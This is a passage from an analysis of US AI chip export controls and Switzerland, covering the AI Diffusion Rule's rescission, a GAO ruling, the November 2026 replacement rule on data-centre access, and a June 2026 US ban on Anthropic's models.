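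The countries that adopted controls earlier also lend some support to Gibson Dunn's explanation that the US put countries in Tier 2 because they had not yet adopted the right controls. Baker McKenzie names the Netherlands, France, Italy and Spain as trading partners that had introduced their own controls while the international regimes were deadlocked. BIS put all four in Tier 1. Four examples can't establish which criterion BIS used, particularly as all four countries are also close US allies. But if the US objected to missing controls, Switzerland had at least partly met that objection by 1 May, two weeks before exporters were due to comply with the rule.

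## What the May 2025 rescission settled

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and undermined diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

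That comes close to what Parmelin had been saying since January. But BIS's complaint, as worded, was about having a second tier at all. BIS named none of those countries and did not say it had put any of them in the wrong tier.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later, but gave no date for either. On the same day, it warned companies about the possible consequences of letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models. BIS was dropping the caps but was still worried about Chinese use of US chips in third countries.

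*Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) listed Switzerland among the countries whose caps the department had removed. This was correct in practice, but the caps legally remained in place for another 18 months.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

BIS published two versions of its announcement. On the webpage the department "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it "initiated" one. The second wording was more accurate, because BIS could delete text from the Code of Federal Regulations only by publishing a new rule in the Federal Register, which took it a long time. Switzerland's law firm, Akin Gump, also used the second wording in a client note, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

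Eight months later, in January 2026, BIS had published neither a repeal nor a replacement. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* that this left exporters with significant uncertainty, since the worldwide licence requirement still appeared in the regulations. That month, BIS issued a rule on exports to China. Until then it had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but it now agreed to consider them case by case, under strict conditions. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so BIS was prepared to consider licensing sales to China of a class of chips that its regulations still capped, on paper, for Switzerland.

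BIS sent a further rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. According to the government's regulatory agenda, BIS meant to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule's changes and replace them with a more streamlined framework. The resulting rules could have included some form of country list, though the agenda entry did not mention one.

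Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. US agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn them. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May, concludes that BIS's planned rescission was not yet a final action, so there was nothing for Congress to review, but that its order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and Commerce should have submitted it.

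Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the order covered everyone subject to the rule and suspended their licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the order as an internal matter.

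GAO's finding that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" is the part of the decision that matters most for Switzerland. A year after the rescission, Swiss buyers were free of the cap only because of an instruction to US enforcement staff. BIS could have withdrawn that instruction much more easily than write a new rule.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it stated that it had never enforced the rule. So US regulations placed Switzerland in Tier 2 for 22 months, but the cap blocked no Swiss orders in that time.

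Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that, despite the repeal, BIS kept its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS would not have to extend that authority to restrict shipments from Taiwan to Switzerland again.

### Three ways the dispute could have ended

SECO had hired Akin Gump to get Switzerland reclassified. Reclassification would have removed the cap and put Swiss companies on the same footing as German ones. It would also have meant that the US government accepted, at least implicitly, that Switzerland met the Tier 1 criteria.

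A special arrangement, such as a doubled cap in return for government assurances, would have left Switzerland in Tier 2.

BIS instead dropped the tiers for every country. Mondaq's *Reversal of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* describes this as the elimination of the three-tier system. Switzerland benefited in the same way as India, Mexico and Austria.

The rescission was in one way better for Swiss buyers than reclassification. Tier 1 companies would have had to sign a certification to import chips without a licence, and now no one had to. Politically, it gave Switzerland less than reclassification would have. Swissinfo had reported in April that Washington did not consider the country an "ally", and no US finding that it belonged in Tier 1 has come to light since. If a future administration brought back a list of favoured destinations, Switzerland would have no earlier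 decision in its favour to cite.

It is unclear how Parmelin and SECO reacted to the rescission, although Akin Gump's engagement ran on until 30 June.

### Did the Swiss campaign contribute?

There is some reason to think Switzerland's objection contributed to the rescission. The diplomatic reason BIS gave resembles that objection, and Morrison Foerster writes that BIS acted amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Switzerland was one of those partners, and its lobbyists were still discussing the rule with congressional staff on 7 May, six days before the announcement.

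But many others were also pressing for the rule to be changed, and some had far more influence in Washington. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule the day the Biden administration announced it. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on the new administration to change it, complaining that it limited American data centres in friendly countries, including Switzerland. Microsoft was therefore making part of the Swiss case publicly before SECO had signed its contract.

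Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland* reported that other Tier 2 governments were also unhappy. The Gulf states had complaints too, and they had money to spend on American chips. On the day BIS announced the rescission, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, another Tier 2 country, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi state-backed company. A cap on such sales plainly conflicted with what the president was there to promote.

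The outcome also suggests that Switzerland did not play a large role. BIS abolished the list rather than adding Switzerland to it, which fits better with objections to the whole rule than with Swiss arguments about Switzerland. Two of the three reasons BIS gave were about American companies. Nearly all of Akin Gump's recorded contacts were in Congress, but the decision belonged to the executive branch.

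The Swiss objection may still have had some influence. The argument about "dozens of countries" is stronger when those countries have complained, and Switzerland had done so early and openly. Swiss diplomats may also have spoken to BIS directly. Settling the matter would take internal US records or testimony from an official who took part. On the present evidence, the US would most likely have rescinded the rule without the Swiss campaign, which at most added one more complaint to the diplomatic case against it.

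### Chips after the rescission

When the rule was rescinded, Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* noted that a replacement might be tied to the tariff negotiations. That could have been awkward for Switzerland, which was already asking Washington for tariff relief. In November 2025, the two governments announced a framework for a trade deal that would cut the US tariff on Swiss goods from 39% to 15%. Even if their negotiators also discussed export controls, Switzerland did not need a concession on the chip cap by then, because BIS was not enforcing it.

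The rule of November 2026 is the closest so far to the promised replacement. It has no country caps and no Tier 2. BIS again requires licences for the countries that needed them before 2025, which do not include Switzerland, and it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Moneycab's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* (2026), a Swiss report on the new restrictions, names the same five. A Swiss university or bank can once more order any number of chips without a US licence, subject to the general bans on certain users and uses.

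A different part of the rule does affect Switzerland, because it applies to data centres "wherever located". An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is from one of those places. BIS decides these applications case by case, and it exempted recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies.

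Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. At 15,825 TPP per chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 7% of the Alps supercomputer, so a mid-sized cloud provider could cross the threshold with one or two large customers. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. The licence requirement also covers changes of use, so a Zurich provider that bought its chips for Swiss banks would need a licence before renting this much capacity to a Chinese company. Providers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one.

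A company based in Switzerland can count as a Chinese customer because of who owns it. Syngenta, the agrochemicals company in Basel, has belonged to a Chinese state-owned group since 2017. If Syngenta wanted to rent more computing power than the threshold from a Swiss data centre, the provider would have to treat it as a customer from China.

Switzerland is much better off than it would have been under Tier 2. Data centres in Zurich and Frankfurt now face the same control, which depends on whom they serve. US officials had defended the AI Diffusion Rule partly by pointing to Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad, and BIS has now addressed that risk without a quota on any country. That supports the Swiss objection that the cap was the wrong tool. It is weaker evidence that Switzerland was as reliable as the Tier 1 countries, because BIS left most of the world off its list of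 risky destinations, not just Switzerland.

Switzerland's position is not guaranteed either. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Switzerland could again face a licence requirement, this time for a stated reason, if Swiss authorities ignored Chinese use of data centres on their territory.

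Bern would also have to persuade more people. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Moneycab reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of holding up tougher controls. An understanding with BIS alone might be worth less now than in early 2025, when it made sense to see BIS as the agency that could fix Switzerland's problem.

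### The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Swiss users lost access to two American AI models for reasons unrelated to chips. The US government banned exports of the strongest models made by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and said that foreign users could no longer have access to them. According to *Anthropic*, a report by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, the ban covered Mythos, a model known for finding weaknesses in company networks, and Fable 5, a reduced version released the week before. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide, including in the United States.

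A chip quota limits how much computing power a country can install. It takes effect slowly, as buyers place new orders, and machines already in the country keep running. A ban on model access can stop a service people are using overnight, however many chips they own. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on models covered exports of their weights, whereas the June ban also applied to customers who only used the models over the internet.

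The US government shut out foreign users in general, including those in Germany and the United Kingdom, which had been in Tier 1. Tier 1 status therefore would not have helped Switzerland, and the ban is not evidence that the US had gone back to treating it as a second-tier country.

The official reason was national security. SRF considered the real motive unclear, because OpenAI and Google had similarly capable models and faced no such restriction. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's model could carry out a 32-step cyberattack on a company by itself, but also that the newest rival models were about as capable. SRF suggested that the ban might be retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to work with the US military on tasks such as identifying targets. That is speculation, though it would explain why the government singled out one company.

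Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told SRF that Switzerland and Europe had no real alternative to American AI. France has Mistral and Switzerland has Apertus, but she did not consider either as good as Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Chips matter here because Swiss researchers trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer. Unrestricted access to Nvidia's hardware lets Switzerland build a fallback, but not yet one that could replace what its users lost in June.

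The shutdown appears to have been temporary, since Anthropic had publicly released a successor, Fable 5.2, by November 2026. The release alone does not show on what terms the US government ended the ban, or whether it kept any limits on users abroad.
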